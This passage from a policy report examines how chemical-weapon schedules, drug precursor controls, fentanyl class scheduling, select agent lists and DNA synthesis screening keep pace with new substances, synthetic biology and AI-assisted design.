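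The amendment added no precursors either. All four entries are in the part of Schedule 1 that covers finished agents. The Australia Group instead added Novichok precursors to its export control list. Russia is not a member of the group, so it could not object there as it had at the OPCW. The schedules require states to report what happens inside their own facilities, but the Australia Group's list controls only exports, so it does not cover a precursor that a company makes and sells within one country.

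The group lists most precursors individually, so it must make a new decision to add an unlisted chemical that could serve the same purpose. Members can also control exports of unlisted goods they suspect will be used for weapons, under the catch-all rules described in a later section.

### What the OPCW's advisers say about AI

The Scientific Advisory Board recommended in 2018 that the OPCW keep assessing AI, and held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. A working group on AI began a one-year mandate on 1 January 2025, according to the report on the board's April session (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General told that session that AI was a priority but encouraged the board to keep a broad view of other technologies. In a response to the board published in June (OPCW, 2025), the Director-General wrote that AI and other enabling technologies were fundamentally reshaping fields such as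 organic chemistry and synthetic biology.

The working group had 15 members from 14 states, including people from universities and the technology and chemical industries. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, the group's March 2026 report, finds that AI tools already help chemists predict the properties of molecules and plan how to make them. The OPCW could use the same tools to anticipate future threats that "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules", but others could use them to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. The working group also expects automated laboratories to change the signs that inspectors look for, because people may be able to run experiments remotely and with less hands-on skill.

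Several of the 16 recommendations are meant to help the OPCW notice dangers sooner. The working group wants the organisation to monitor AI continuously, because no single assessment stays sufficient for long. It also recommends keeping an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that give the public access without any checks. The OPCW would work with experts from member states to list warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. The group also recommends that OPCW staff explore using AI to map the chemicals that resemble known agents, estimate how toxic and detectable they are, and find out where production could rely on unlisted chemicals.

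None of the 16 recommendations proposes a new entry on the schedules or a change to the procedure for adding one. This omission is notable because the Novichoks went unlisted, despite warnings, because no government was willing to propose them. AI could make the problem worse by producing many more candidates than members are used to considering. The 2019 amendment took more than a year of diplomacy to add four entries, and relations among the members have not obviously improved since. In November 2025 the head of China's delegation said that politicisation and division were "challenging the tradition of decision-making by consensus", according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster.

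The proposed map of unlisted chemicals would also bring back the dilemma that kept the Novichoks off the original schedules. To list a dangerous chemical from the map, a state would have to describe it to 192 other members, and the schedules are public. Broad family entries might avoid singling out the most dangerous chemicals, but they would cover more substances with peaceful uses in industry and research.

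## Does listing whole families of chemicals keep up with new drug precursors?

Listing drug precursors in groups seems to slow traffickers down more than listing them one at a time, but it has not stopped them from finding substitutes. In March 2024 a UN vote put two groups of closely related precursors under control, and according to the EU, traffickers took nearly two years to find replacements. The United States went further in 2018 and used a single description to control thousands of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl. The agency responsible reports that this deterred new variants. But the description also covers compounds that nobody has tested, and some may be harmless or medically useful.

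### How long a UN listing takes

The most recent additions to the tables of the 1988 convention took about a year to go from the end of assessment to the start of controls, even though nobody objected. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) finished assessing the 18 chemicals in November 2023, according to the UN Information Service (2023). The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on 19 March 2024, and the controls took effect on 3 December. The 180-day wait cannot have begun before early June, eleven weeks after the vote.

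Customs officers will have to wait longer for a reliable way to spot the chemicals in trade records. According to the INCB's *Precursors* (2025), the World Customs Organization has been asked to give each of the 18 its own customs code, but the next edition of the codes is due in 2028. Until then, governments can choose to adopt interim codes.

The Commission used to add few precursors. A speaker at its March 2024 session counted ten added since 2014, according to informal notes in CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties Monday morning* (2024). Over the same period, the Commission had placed 78 new drugs under control. At least five of the ten were fentanyl precursors, including three added in March 2022. In 2024, the Commission voted to add 18 chemicals in one session, which brought the total to 51.

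The process also depends on governments reporting what they find, and many don't. Only 81 of the convention's 191 member states sent the INCB their 2023 data by the June 2024 deadline, and 26 had sent nothing for at least ten years. If a new precursor turns up mainly in countries that file no reports, the INCB may have little evidence for recommending a listing.

### Designer precursors

The INCB defines a designer precursor as a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made specifically to get around the controls and usually with no recognised legitimate use. In its report for 2018, it said the treaty framework did not adequately address such chemicals. Controls on older precursors work partly by stopping criminals from diverting them from legal trade. A designer precursor has no legal trade to monitor, and the people who make and ship it have no duty to declare it until it is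 listed.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied a proposal for new EU rules, has the best published figures on what happened after each listing. The table shows selected years. The seizure figures cover precursors for all drugs, while the last column counts only designer precursors for amphetamine and its close relatives.

| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional precursors seized (tonnes) | Amphetamine designer precursors listed by the EU |
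|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 1 |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 | – |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | – |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | – |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | – |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 1 |

According to the European Commission, seizures of the chemical the EU listed in late 2013 dropped significantly afterwards. A replacement emerged in 2018. Traffickers expected the EU to list it too, so they moved on to another before the EU acted. The EU listed both replacements in 2020 and seizures of them declined, but by then traffickers were preparing the next set.

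The totals support this account only in part. Seizures of designer precursors fell by 78 per cent in 2014, but seizures of traditional precursors fell by 91 per cent, so 2013 may just have been an unusual year. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look. The longer trend is clearer, with designer precursors making up about 90 per cent of the key precursors seized in 2023, after a decade in which the EU had repeatedly listed them by name.

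The European Commission blames both the slow pace and the limited scope of these listings. Adding one chemical can easily take a year, because the draft has to go through public feedback, a notification to trading partners and a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council can object. Traffickers can design a substitute in less time. EU action alone also had limited reach. Two of the four chemicals the EU listed in 2020 stayed widely available because the UN did not list them until 2024.

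EU law did allow authorities to act against unlisted chemicals through a catch-all clause. Like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, the clause applies based on a chemical's intended use. But it permits member states to adopt catch-all measures without requiring them to, and few did. Authorities also struggled to gather enough evidence to justify acting. At the EU's external border, the clause let them block a suspicious shipment but not seize it.

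### From single names to groups

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs first took up the problem of closely related chemicals in March 2022, when its resolution 65/3 encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals as well as individual ones. The INCB welcomed this as a way to disrupt the cycle of listing and substitution. The resolution did not change the international tables. The INCB first applied the idea to them in its recommendation of November 2023.

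Two of the 18 chemicals in that recommendation were fentanyl precursors. The other 16 were designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, in two series of closely related chemicals. The European Commission notes that most of these related chemicals had never been found anywhere, so they did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in illegal manufacture. Every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs still voted to list them. Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended a similar approach for the Novichoks.

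It probably helped that the 16 had no known legitimate use and no regular trade, so listing them put very little burden on industry. There was also plenty of evidence against the two series as a whole. The INCB reported seizures of almost 56 tons of one series, enough to make about 15 tons of amphetamine or methamphetamine, and almost 45 tons of the other, enough to make about 17 tons of ecstasy.

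The 2024 decisions still named every chemical. The Commission accepted the INCB's proposal to put the relatives in footnotes to their parent chemicals, but a relative that appears in neither the table nor a footnote remains uncontrolled. The decisions are therefore a halfway step towards class-based listing, which controls a whole family by description. Naming each chemical also makes the decisions easy to apply, since a laboratory that has identified a chemical can look it up.

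Little more changed in the next two years. The INCB's proposal for the March 2025 session would only have moved one chemical already in the table into a footnote. In 2026, the Commission followed WHO's advice and controlled three new substances, all of them finished drugs, according to WHO (2026). Russia said at the 2026 session that it had submitted further substances and precursors for control, according to the notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

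The main official verdict on the 2024 listing is a speech published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *EU Statement at CND69 on International Narcotics Control Board, 11 March 2026* (2026). In it, the EU called the listing a remarkable success that led criminals to take "nearly two years to identify viable alternative designer precursors". The EU supports this approach and gave no seizure figures, so I would treat the claim with some caution. The controls had been in force for only fifteen months when the EU spoke, so the two years must be counted from the vote or earlier, and the wording implies that traffickers had found alternatives by early 2026. Traffickers had switched chemicals even before the EU's 2020 listing, so two years would be a real improvement, though it is only about twice as long as the UN took to go from a finished assessment to a control in force.

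### National lists and the cost to legal trade

Some governments have gone further than the UN. According to the European Commission, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, since September 2024, China control families or derivatives of listed precursors. National governments can also act faster than the UN. In September 2026 China raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, and extended the requirement to their possible salts. The change took effect the day China announced it, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). Diplomacy may have influenced the timing, since ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) linked the change to a forthcoming summit.

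The EU still lists precursors one by one, including the nine whose controls began in September 2026. The December 2025 proposal would merge the EU's two precursor regulations into one. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, says it aims to reduce paperwork and create a framework that adapts better to changes in the drug market. The European Parliament was still considering the proposal in June 2026.

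Wider listing could cost legitimate businesses more than the UN's 2024 decisions did. Companies in the EU legally use about 10.6 million tonnes of listed precursors a year, in products that include medicines, cosmetics and batteries. In a survey of 81 companies for the European Commission, 29 said the rules imposed unnecessary burdens and another 29 found the burdens acceptable. The Commission itself thinks the rules are too strict on the small quantities needed for research or kept as laboratory reference samples. As traffickers move to designer precursors, companies still pay for controls on chemicals that traffickers use less.

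Enforcement is also harder when a chemical is new. It may have no standard name, no registry number and no reference sample for a forensic laboratory to compare it with. In a public consultation, 38 of 53 respondents called identifying substances a major or moderate problem. A family description can determine whether a chemical is illegal before anyone has made it, but enforcers still have to identify the chemicals they find.

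### The US control of fentanyl's relatives

The United States applied listing by class to finished drugs rather than precursors. Fentanyl is a legal but strictly controlled painkiller, and illegal manufacturers had been selling modified versions that were not on any schedule. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reviewed 17 of these and collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths from a limited number of jurisdictions. On 6 February 2018, it issued a temporary order that placed "fentanyl-related substances" as a class in Schedule I, the strictest of the five US drug schedules.

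Until then the DEA and Congress had generally listed such drugs individually. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the law also treated an unlisted drug as controlled if it resembled a listed drug in its effects or composition and someone intended it for human consumption. The DEA considered this rule less effective than listing. The 2018 order instead defined the class by chemical structure, so a new variant that fits the definition is illegal from the moment someone makes it. The class excludes fentanyl itself and variants that have their own entries.

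The order was meant to last two years. Permanent listing by the DEA seems to have required evidence that did not exist, because the class contains thousands of chemicals and nobody knows how many of them are potent, addictive or medically useful. Only Congress could permanently list the whole class without such evidence, and it kept postponing the decision, extending the order in February 2020 and several more times after that. The Senate Judiciary Committee's fact sheet *The Halt All Lethal Trafficking of (HALT) Fentanyl Act (S.331)* compared the repeated extensions to a game of whack-a-mole. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the listing permanent in July 2025, nearly seven and a half years after the order.

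The act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that fit the definition. The list helps police and chemists apply the rule, but a substance missing from it is still controlled if it fits the definition. The UN tables, by contrast, cover only the substances they name.

### Did new variants stop appearing?

The DEA reports that the order effectively deterred people from creating new fentanyl-related substances, according to a 2025 bill summary from the office of Senator Cassidy, one of the bill's sponsors. Court figures are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. For substances controlled only through the class, the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* gives two federal trafficking cases in the 2019 financial year and one in 2020. Several more were awaiting sentence in 2021, and no separate figures exist for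 later years.

The small number of cases could mean that manufacturers gave up on new variants, that prosecutors preferred charges involving better-known drugs, or that laboratories failed to identify the new ones. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, set out considerations for deciding whether to keep the order.

China, like the United States, now controls fentanyl-related substances as a class. Xinhua's *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control* (2026) reports that China controls three whole families of substances, along with 412 individually listed ones. If suppliers in China stopped offering new variants, the US order may be only part of the reason.

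The class control was never likely to reduce trafficking in fentanyl itself, which was already illegal outside medicine. Federal trafficking cases for fentanyl rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. Cases involving its analogues rose from 126 to 348, though most of these cases probably concerned individually listed drugs. Other drugs also appeared that no description of fentanyl's structure would cover. The US delegate told the Commission in March 2026 that traffickers were adapting and that further depressants were entering the drug supply. Britain described a new generic control on another family of synthetic opioids. It isn't clear whether the ban on fentanyl's relatives pushed manufacturers towards these drugs or whether the drugs would have appeared anyway.

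### Harmless compounds, research and prison sentences

Critics of the US definition say it covers both too much and too little. The Congressional Research Service reports that it may include substances with no effect on the body and may leave out dangerous opioids with a different structure. The first problem matters more for the people affected, because handling a Schedule I drug is legal only within federally approved research. A chemist looking for a safer painkiller or an overdose treatment would need a registration even to test whether a compound in the class has any effect.

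Critics also object to the criminal penalties. A letter to congressional leaders, published as Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021), argued that class-wide control would worsen pretrial detention, mass incarceration and racial disparities in prisons. Others worried about people who unknowingly possess a variant. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform group, also warned of unjust prosecutions and lost research, but it did not want the order simply to lapse because that would remove any deterrent effect.

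Congress answered the researchers with several changes that apply to all Schedule I drugs:

- Researchers with certain federal funding, or with permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test a new drug, can notify the DEA instead of making a full application. Those already registered for Schedule I or II work can start within 30 days, and the DEA has 45 days to act on newcomers.
- Colleagues can work under one scientist's registration, and one registration can cover several sites of the same institution in the same city or county.
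- A scientist with a Schedule I registration who is already studying a substance when it enters the schedule can carry on, provided they apply within 90 days.
- Registered researchers can make small quantities of a substance for their own studies without a separate manufacturing registration.

These changes should help a university laboratory with a federal grant more than a small company without one, which can't use the notification route unless it has permission to test a new drug. They also help only after someone has decided that a compound is worth the paperwork, which will probably never happen for many of the thousands of untested compounds in the class.

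On sentencing, Congress sided with those who wanted stricter controls. The HALT Fentanyl Act expressly applies quantity-based mandatory minimum sentences to certain offences involving fentanyl-related substances. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would have exempted those offences, created a fast way to remove a substance that proved harmless, and allowed courts to resentence people convicted over it. The HALT Fentanyl Act has no such fast route. The DEA can still remove a substance through its usual procedure, but someone would first have to study it and then press for the change. The record of the select agent list suggests that this could take years.

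A definition based on effects would avoid some of these problems. A US bill of 2019 would have controlled opioids according to how they act in the body, whatever their structure. Singapore's delegate told the Commission in March 2026 that the country had moved in 2024 from defining substances by chemical structure towards defining them by their capacity to affect the mind. Such a rule would leave out inactive compounds and catch structurally unrelated drugs that have the same effect. But showing what a new compound does to people usually takes experiments or evidence from users, while a chemist can check its structure against a definition on paper.

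## Why did synthetic biology put lists of organisms in doubt?

Drug laws can define a family of chemicals by its structure, but lists of pathogens mostly name species. Synthetic biology, in which biologists make genetic material to order and use it to redesign organisms, made those names a weaker basis for control. Someone might build a listed virus without obtaining a sample, alter it until its name no longer clearly applied, or create an organism that had no name. US advisory bodies have studied the problem since 2006. Their reports show that the lists are incomplete but don't show that they are useless, mainly because known pathogens have remained the likelier threat.

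### A virus made without a sample

In 2002, the year Congress extended the select agent rules to possession, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. The virus killed human cells in the laboratory and paralysed or killed mice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that virologists had little reason to be surprised, because David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had sequenced the virus's genome in 1981 and soon afterwards showed that cells given DNA copied from the virus would produce it.

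The earlier experiment had started from the virus's own genetic material, but the 2002 team needed only sequence data and DNA from commercial suppliers. Eckard Wimmer, one of its three members, described the study to the *New York Times* as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". The select agent rules work best when a pathogen passes from one registered laboratory to another, because each transfer leaves a record. A laboratory that makes its own virus receives no shipment, so no sender checks whether it has registered.

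The rules already covered genetic material that could directly produce a listed virus, along with genes for working versions of listed toxins. An unregistered laboratory that synthesized either was breaking the law, but the government was less likely to find out.

### The advisory board's three concerns

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, raised three concerns about lists of organisms in a December 2006 report. Laboratories could increasingly make pathogens instead of acquiring samples, natural variation and deliberate changes made it unclear which organisms a list of species covered, and synthetic biology might produce new pathogens unrelated to existing ones.

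These concerns do not all count equally against a list. A synthesised copy of a listed virus is still on the list, so the weakness is in enforcement. If someone alters a listed virus, officials need a way to decide whether the name still applies, as CDC does when it rules on altered strains of Junín virus. Only an entirely new pathogen falls completely outside the list until someone adds it.

The board proposed that a group of scientists consider replacing the list with a system that predicts features, such as the ability to cause disease, from genetic material. The National Institutes of Health commissioned the study from the National Research Council, which appointed a committee of 13. Many members had some involvement in research on select agents, and one was chief scientific officer of a company that sold synthetic DNA.

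### Why the committee ruled out prediction

The committee reported in 2010 that nobody could predict from a sequence whether an organism belonged on the list, and that this would not change in the foreseeable future. Part of the reason is that "select agent" is a policy label. According to the National Research Council, officials also consider public perception, economic damage, intelligence reports and whether treatments exist, and no genome contains that information. For example, vaccines later helped get African horse sickness virus off the list without changing the virus's genes.

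The biological features are hard to predict too. The committee ranked what must be predicted from least to most difficult: the function of a single protein, groups of proteins working together, a whole organism in controlled conditions, and organisms interacting in their natural environment. Disease is among the hardest to predict because it depends on the host and the surroundings as well as the microbe. Even within one species, some strains cause disease and others don't. The committee concluded that the only reliable guide to an agent's danger was experience with it. Prediction good enough for regulation might be decades away, or more than a century.

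A legal rule also has to be more certain than a scientific forecast usually is. Breaking the select agent rules could mean up to ten years in prison, so a laboratory needs to know whether the rules apply to its work. A forecast that a sequence is probably dangerous would not be enough to determine this.

The National Research Council committee did not want a research programme to close the gap. Anyone who could predict from a genome how dangerous an organism would be could also use that knowledge to design a dangerous one, so research meant to improve the list might help people make weapons. The committee advised officials to watch general progress in biology instead. It also took some reassurance from the link between prediction and design, because people who could not predict what a new genome would do could not reliably design a new pathogen.

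The committee allowed for one exception. Scientists can sometimes find a working molecule by testing very large numbers of candidates, without understanding why it works. By 2010, nobody had produced a whole new genome that way, and the committee thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could do so quickly.

### Drawing a clearer line around each name

The committee rejected prediction, but it thought sequences could help when it was unclear which organisms a species name covered. It proposed classifying a new sequence by comparing it with known ones, without trying to predict what the organism would do.

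Suppose a publisher has to decide whether a manuscript is a copy of a particular novel. The publisher needs to know how many of the novel's chapters are in it and how closely each follows the original, but not whether the manuscript is any good. Comparing it with similar books also helps, since two detective stories can have a lot in common without one being a copy of the other.

The National Research Council report proposes much the same approach. For each listed agent, experts would choose a set of genetic parts a sequence must contain to count as complete, and decide how similar each part must be to known versions. The committee called these two tests content and distance. The experts would set the boundary by looking at the agent's nearest harmless relatives, so that vaccine strains and weakened research strains fell outside it.

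A definition in a 2004 law had already confused the two tests. Congress made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, and included any derivative with more than 85 per cent of the virus's gene sequence. That could mean a fragment containing 85 per cent of the sequence, or a complete sequence that is 85 per cent the same. If it means similarity, the law also bans vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein and colleagues report that DNA manufacturers worried about unwittingly helping a customer commit a serious crime, and the 2006 board recommended repealing the provision.

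Species names also leave unclear how closely a DNA order can resemble a listed agent before the rules apply. Each DNA company had to decide this for itself, with little guidance from regulators. A shared sequence definition would let two companies check the same order and reach the same answer.

The clearer boundary would still be partly arbitrary. Many sequences inside it would never produce a working organism, although that matters little if nobody has a legitimate reason to make them. A dangerous sequence could also fall outside it. A sequence unlike any known agent would start out unregulated, so the proposal would clarify what the list covers without extending it to entirely new organisms.

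The method would not work at all for some agents. At the time, the list included the agent of mad cow disease, which is a misfolded form of a protein that cattle make naturally. The harmful and harmless forms have identical sequences, so only a laboratory test can distinguish them.

Keeping the definitions up to date would also take continuing work. The committee estimated that the 82 agents then on the list would require several thousand sequence profiles, a small full-time staff and regular advice from panels of scientists. It suggested issuing a new version every two years, because laboratories need time to adapt to new rules. This seems reasonable, but it means accepting some revision lag for the sake of stable rules.

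The committee said that such a system could be built but did not recommend building it. It advised officials to define clearly what each name covers and to weigh the benefits of a sequence-based system against its cost and complexity. It also discussed a simpler rule, which would cover a sequence if a reasonable person would judge it complete and closer to a listed agent than to anything else. But a company unsure how to apply that rule might refuse every order with a related sequence, including those for vaccine research.

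### A yellow flag for suspicious sequences

A strict boundary leaves out partial matches that may deserve further review. The committee suggested a "yellow flag" for sequences of concern, stretches of genetic material that might contribute to a threat but are not select agents themselves. A central database would hold the sequences and the experimental evidence on each. Panels of scientists would review the evidence and then clear the sequence, ask for more study or suggest considering it for the select agent list.

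A flag would not restrict access to a sequence or carry any penalty. If an order matched a flagged sequence, the DNA company could contact the customer, check that the work was legitimate and make sure the customer knew about the possible danger. Because no legal duties would follow automatically, the panels could flag a sequence on early evidence and remove the flag later without a formal rulemaking. The committee expected predictive methods to become useful here first, since a forecast too uncertain to support a criminal charge can still justify a call to the customer.

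The system was meant to make it harder to obtain a weapon undetected and to stop well-meaning researchers from making something hazardous by mistake. The National Research Council committee believed that mistakes were much more likely than deliberate weapons, but it said this was intuition and that neither probability could be estimated. A warning should work well on a careful scientist who has overlooked a risk. It would do less to stop someone who intended harm, although the company might notice the order and could keep a record for investigators.

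A shared database of worrying sequences could also help people who want to cause harm. The committee considered the added risk small because the database would draw on published research. That reasoning is weaker for new findings, which a fast-moving system would be most useful for.

### Why known agents seemed the likelier threat

The committee ranked possible threats from synthetic biology by how difficult they would be to carry out. It judged that modifying listed agents was feasible, that combining parts from several organisms was possible but unlikely to work without a large research programme, and that designing a pathogen from scratch was beyond the science of the time.

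Based on this ranking, the National Research Council committee defended a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous. The select agent rules exist to restrict access to such pathogens, and the committee saw no more reason to expect the rules to stop unknown synthetic organisms than new diseases in nature. It thought laboratory safety and public health measures were a better defence against both. This is a strong argument for keeping a list, because a known pathogen has a record of causing disease, while most untested new designs would probably do nothing.

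The argument depends on officials adding new agents promptly. The committee expected a new danger to appear first as a natural disease or an accident in legitimate research. Scientists would then study it, and officials could list it. But in 2010, when the committee published this account, the SARS coronavirus was still not on the list seven years after its outbreak.

The committee also criticised the list because researchers could not always tell why an agent was on it. Some agents seemed to be there because someone had once experimented with them as weapons, even though those experiments might have shown that the agent was unstable or hard to spread. The committee wanted clear criteria, regular reassessment and a ranking by risk. HHS and USDA introduced such a ranking two years later, when they created Tier 1.

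### From organisms to capabilities

The US Department of Defense later asked for a broader way to judge the risks. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) assessed what people could do with the technology, instead of starting with a list of organisms. Michael Imperiale, who chaired the report's committee, said that concern depends on "the specific applications or capabilities" that synthetic biology enables, according to Lab Online's *Synthetic biology could be misused to create weapons*. Patrick Boyle, another committee member, said in Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) that "you can't simply rely on list-based methods" to keep track of possible agents.

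Denton (2018), in *NASEM Report*, notes that the framework has four factors: how easy the technology is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources someone would need, and how far authorities could prevent or limit the harm. A committee can apply these to an activity even if the organism involved is on no list. It can also lower its level of concern when a vaccine or a better detection method appears, without having to decide whether a species should stay on a list.

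The committee's highest concerns in 2018 were the re-creation of known disease-causing viruses, changes that make existing bacteria more dangerous, and the use of engineered microbes to make harmful biochemicals. The first two start with pathogens scientists already know, which supports the 2010 judgement. A list of organisms covers the third less well, because the starting microbe could be harmless.

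The framework helps governments set priorities, but it can't fully replace a list. A laboratory manager can look up a bacterium on the select agent list and find out whether to register. A four-factor assessment requires expert judgement, and two groups of experts may disagree about the result. Boyle's remark therefore seems right but incomplete. Governments can't rely on lists alone, but they still need some way to tell laboratories exactly when legal duties apply.

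The National Academies returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on AI in the life sciences. It found that AI tools could help design individual molecules, including toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because there was too little suitable data to train them on. Users would also still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. The report recommended watching for new datasets that might change this assessment.

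Part of that assessment looked dated within months. In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested around 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the team based its designs on a well-studied natural virus. Still, the work shows that people can produce new working genomes without being able to predict reliably which ones will work. The 2010 committee had treated prediction and design as closely linked, and its exception for trial and error matters more now than it did then.

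Most of the designs failed, which also suggests that prediction is still far too uncertain for a criminal law. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank report, nonetheless calls for DNA screening that considers a sequence's function, because screening against lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. This revives the advisory board's 2006 idea, but as a way to decide which orders need closer attention. The yellow flag was meant for the same sort of use, in which errors that would be unacceptable in a legal definition can be tolerated.

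### How a list can narrow attention

Sam Weiss Evans raises a different objection in *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing paper published in June 2026. Evans argues that each part of the US system recognises only the concerns its existing tools can address, and calls this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. Officials who work with export controls, for instance, tend to overlook dangers those controls can't address. Federal biosafety conditions apply to institutions that receive federal money, so a growing share of privately funded research escapes them.

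According to Evans, the select agent list encourages scientists to assume that research raises no security concerns if it doesn't involve a listed agent. If so, the list makes people less alert to whatever it leaves out, which is worse than a gap in coverage alone. The claim is plausible, since registration, inspections and FBI checks apply only to listed agents. But the paper has no survey or case to show how common the attitude is, and its purpose is to argue for a new federal institution. It is also unclear whether scientists would be more alert without a list.

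Evans wants officials to identify a danger before they choose a tool, and to be able to create new tools when the existing ones don't fit. Officials would test new rules before applying them widely, then revise them regularly. A bill introduced in 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require the White House to look for gaps in the current system and plan how to consolidate it.

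Putting one body in charge might help with dangers that no agency clearly covers. It would not guarantee speed, since the delay in listing SARS arose within a single agency. Regular revision would address that kind of delay more directly, although laboratories and companies would have to keep up with the changes. Evans does not propose abolishing lists. The Federation of American Scientists paper describes them as appropriate "when the level of concern is already known", which is close to the 2010 committee's position.

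### Mirror life

Mirror life is probably the clearest example of a danger with no relative on any list. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody had made one when 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in the journal *Science* in December 2024.

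The scientists argued that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend on the shapes of molecules. The bacteria might also resist many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria, and so spread widely. The scientists thought making such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, but they did not call for an end to research on mirror-image molecules for medicines.

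Comparing sequences would help little in judging this danger. The danger would come from the form of the molecules throughout the organism, so the bacteria would not need to share any harmful gene with a known pathogen. The protein behind mad cow disease posed a similar problem for the 2010 proposal. The 2010 committee considered actual experience with an agent the only reliable guide, but officials could not wait for that experience here, because someone would first have to make the organism.

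A government can still write a rule about mirror bacteria by describing them as a class, and a 2026 US policy covered in a later section mentions mirror organisms. CDC listed the coronavirus hybrids before any had caused an outbreak, but both parent viruses had already killed people. The case against mirror bacteria is inferred from what scientists know about immunity and ecology. The select agent list would also suit them poorly, because registration allows approved laboratories to keep and study an agent, while the scientists behind the warning wanted no laboratory to make mirror bacteria.

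## Can the screening of DNA orders keep up by updating its reference data?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA compare orders with reference data on dangerous sequences. A company can add an entry and apply it to the next order, without the votes and rulemakings that slow official lists. But the reference data has mostly followed those lists, so it has shared their delays. US guidance did not go beyond listed agents until 2023, and the government adopted a policy with independently tested screening tools only in November 2026. Updates have helped detect proteins redesigned with AI, but only after researchers found that screening could miss them.

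### How a company checks an order

Screening covers both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with a database and flags any sequence of concern, which under screening rules includes DNA from select agents. An expert then reviews the match. In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol that let the expert accept a flagged order, ask for further checks on the customer or reject the order. Customers who wanted DNA from a select agent had to explain what it was for. A vaccine laboratory could therefore still buy a flagged sequence once the company had confirmed that the laboratory was genuine.

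Companies had started screening voluntarily several years earlier. Epstein and colleagues describe how Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first to do so, tested a program called Blackwatch after the 2001 anthrax letters. The program compared orders with the genomes of select agents, using its own database to keep customers' designs confidential. But in June 2006 a *Guardian* journalist, who had taken scientific advice to minimize the hazard, used an invented company name to buy a fragment of the smallpox genome. The article revealed that many suppliers screened only some orders or none.

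In 2009 the industry argued over whether a regularly updated list would be enough. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would continually update. Even with frequent updates, such a list contains only what somebody has thought to add. A rival code of conduct called for comparing each order with GenBank, the US government's database of public DNA sequences, and having experts judge the closest match. The automatic check was faster and cheaper, which mattered because the falling price of DNA left little money to pay for experts. Critics considered it less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its sponsors withdrew it by September.

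### Why screening began with listed agents

HHS published the first US guidance, which was voluntary, in October 2010. HHS asked companies to flag sequences that matched a select agent, or an agent on the US export control list, more closely than they matched anything else. Some commenters had asked for a broader definition of concern or a government database of dangerous sequences. HHS rejected both requests because nobody had objective criteria for deciding which genes from other organisms were dangerous. Earlier that year, the National Research Council's committee had reached a similar conclusion about predicting danger from a sequence.

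Epstein and colleagues give two further reasons for the narrow definition. The law already regulated the listed agents, so companies did not have to decide which sequences were dangerous. It would also have seemed illogical to restrict the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally acquire.

These reasons were sensible, but relying on the lists gave screening the same gaps. For example, the SARS coronavirus was not a select agent until 2012, so until then the guidance covered its sequences only if the export control list did. HHS allowed companies to look for other sequences but gave no advice on which ones.

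The IGSC's shared database reduced this problem but did not remove it. By 2017 the database combined the select agent list, the Australia Group's list and other national lists, so a company using it could benefit from whichever government acted first. The consortium's protocol required an update every year, but the required updates added only sequences that an authoritative body had already identified as potentially hazardous. A yearly update therefore could not make up for a nine-year delay in listing. Combining lists can also prolong over-blocking, because an agent that one government removes stays in the database if another government still lists it.

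US officials chose voluntary guidance partly because they expected it to be easier to update than a law, but HHS took thirteen years to publish a revision. One warning came in January 2018, when Canadian virologists reported making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a regulated virus, but it is in the same genus as smallpox. Government and industry began to consider stronger screening, and the revised guidance followed five years later.

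### What changed in 2023

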